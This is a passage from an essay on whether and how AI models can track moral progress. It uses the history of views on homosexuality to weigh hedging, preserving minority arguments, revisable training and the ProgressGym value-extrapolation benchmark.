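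One proposed minimal test of moral progress is meant to avoid relying on contested values. A change counts as progress if it makes large-scale catastrophic suffering substantially less likely without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. The test suits the proposal's main example, damage to the climate and other species, but is little help with homosexuality, where the gains came mostly from ending punishment, stigma and unwanted treatment. The proposal does not present this as the only kind of moral progress.

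### Expressing uncertainty

The simplest response is for a model to state its moral views with less confidence. In 1972, an assistant that told users about the studies contradicting the diagnosis of homosexuality as a mental disorder would have served them better than one that only repeated the diagnosis. But if an assistant today were that cautious about everything, a teenager who asked whether being gay meant something was wrong with them might get a summary of both sides instead of being told that nothing is wrong.

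If a model hedges every answer equally, users can't tell which answers are more certain. It would be more useful to state firmly that homosexuality is not a disorder, report that people disagree about the morality of same-sex acts, and explain which premises that disagreement depends on. The model would have to judge which questions are settled, and it could be wrong. An assistant in 1972 would probably have treated it as settled that homosexuality was a disorder.

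Acting cautiously is no easier than speaking cautiously. Williams points out that someone unsure about the moral status of animals can become a vegan, but many questions have no safe option because mistakes are possible on both sides. Even where caution is possible, guarding against one catastrophe uses resources that could help prevent another.

### Keeping minority arguments

Developers could keep dissenting arguments in the training data, including those that most people now find offensive. A filter that removed unpopular or indecent writing before 1973 would have discarded much of the dissent of the time.

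The drawback is that most minority views are not neglected truths. The same policy would preserve arguments for treating homosexuality as a disease, along with a good deal of racism and crank theories, and nobody can reliably separate the neglected truths from the rest in advance. A developer might reasonably keep the arguments and filter out abuse, though hostile and sympathetic readers would disagree about what counts as abuse.

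Keeping the text may also achieve little on its own. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that when most post-training examples favor one answer, the model can learn to give that answer almost every time. A minority argument could then remain in the model but hardly ever reach a user. Developers would need to include that argument in the example answers too, or have the model reason through the opposing cases before it answered.

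### Making values easy to revise

Because nobody knows which values will need to change, Williams recommends keeping society flexible. He gives the example of the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861 but the states did not ratify. It would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. He argues that even its supporters should have seen the danger of making permanent a policy they might be wrong about. He suggests that legislatures write laws that expire unless people with experience of them choose to renew them. The equivalent for a model would be a scheduled review of its moral training.

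Whether retraining would work depends on the method. Liu and colleagues started with eleven versions of one model, whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every version back to an even balance when the new examples were split roughly equally between the two parties. Direct preference optimisation left the versions close to where they had started unless most of the new examples came from the opposing side. A third method, GRPO, samples several answers and reinforces the higher-scoring ones. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of examples restored the balance for some of the starting versions.

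Supervised fine-tuning was therefore among the easiest methods to reverse. It was also among those that most exaggerated the majority view, so a developer who chose it for its flexibility would have to watch the balance of the examples closely.

A model that its developers can easily revise may also be easy for other people to manipulate. In the same study, one intervention applied while the models were answering flipped 58% of the answers from models that had been politically neutral throughout a two-stage training, but only 2% from those that had leaned Republican throughout. These figures come from one small model and one kind of disagreement, but they suggest a trade-off, since the model most open to revision was also the easiest to manipulate.

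Someone must also decide whether a revision corrects a mistake. If a company reviewed its assistant's view of homosexuality against current American polls, the recent dip in acceptance might lead the company to make the assistant slightly less accepting, even though a few years' change in opinion is not a moral argument.

### Training on the course of moral change

Qiu and colleagues propose that models should learn how values change as well as what people value now. For *ProgressGym*, they trained 18 models on 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, using two models to represent the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They describe each model's values with 19 scores, based on 5,104 questions about topics such as honesty, loyalty and the origin of the universe.

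They then set three tasks for any method of training an assistant. In the first, the assistant has to keep up as the historical values change from one century to the next. In the second, it has to anticipate the values of later centuries. The third simulates the assistant and the historical model learning from each other, to test whether the assistant holds back change.

The simplest baseline retrains the assistant on each century's preferences. The alternative extrapolates them. If ω is 1 when a century's model prefers one answer to a question and −1 when it prefers the other, the straight-line forecast for the next century is

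$$\tilde{\omega}_{n+1} = 2\omega_n - \omega_{n-1}$$

Suppose the nineteenth-century model preferred an answer that condemned same-sex relations (−1) and the twentieth-century model preferred one that accepted them (1). The forecast would be 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3, and the method would include the accepting answer three times in the assistant's training data. If the models' preferences were reversed, it would include the condemning answer three times.

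The results do not clearly favour extrapolation. On the task of anticipating later values, a more complex forecast scored 29.5 and simple retraining scored 23.3 when the researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the assistant with a model of people's ratings. With direct preference optimisation, simple retraining scored higher, at 31.7 to 30.1. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

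The historical models also represent people of the past poorly. Like the models fine-tuned on old bestsellers, they began as a modern model, in this case Llama 3. Another modern model cleaned the old documents and put them into modern English. The researchers report that the models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Each step covers a century, so the twentieth-century models combine text from before and after 1973. Models trained from scratch on period text would suit this work better.

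A deeper problem is how to define progress. To remain neutral, Qiu and colleagues don't assume that values ought to move in any particular direction. An assistant scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries, so whatever came later counts as better. If a society had become more cruel, an assistant that anticipated the cruelty would have scored well. Someone who thinks that sexual morality has declined would see the same fault in a system that learned from the twentieth century to become more permissive.

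A trend in public opinion can mislead even someone who welcomes where opinion eventually went. Among Americans who chose one of the General Social Survey's four answers, the share calling same-sex relations "always wrong" rose from 74% in 1973 to 78% in 1987. Extending a straight line through those two points gives 82% for 2001, but the survey found 59% in 2000. An assistant trained in 1987 to follow that trend would have become more condemning shortly before public opinion turned.

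Qiu and colleagues mention another approach, in which AI systems would help with moral philosophy instead of extrapolating from data. One reason they give is that extrapolation can strengthen or weaken existing moral ideas but may not produce new ones. Developers who took this approach would have to decide when to trust a model's argument over most people's judgment, which brings back Kenward and Sinclair's worry about legitimacy. But the approach is closer than extrapolation to what Bentham did. He asked whom sex between men harmed and concluded that it should be legal, though no trend in the English opinion of his day pointed that way.
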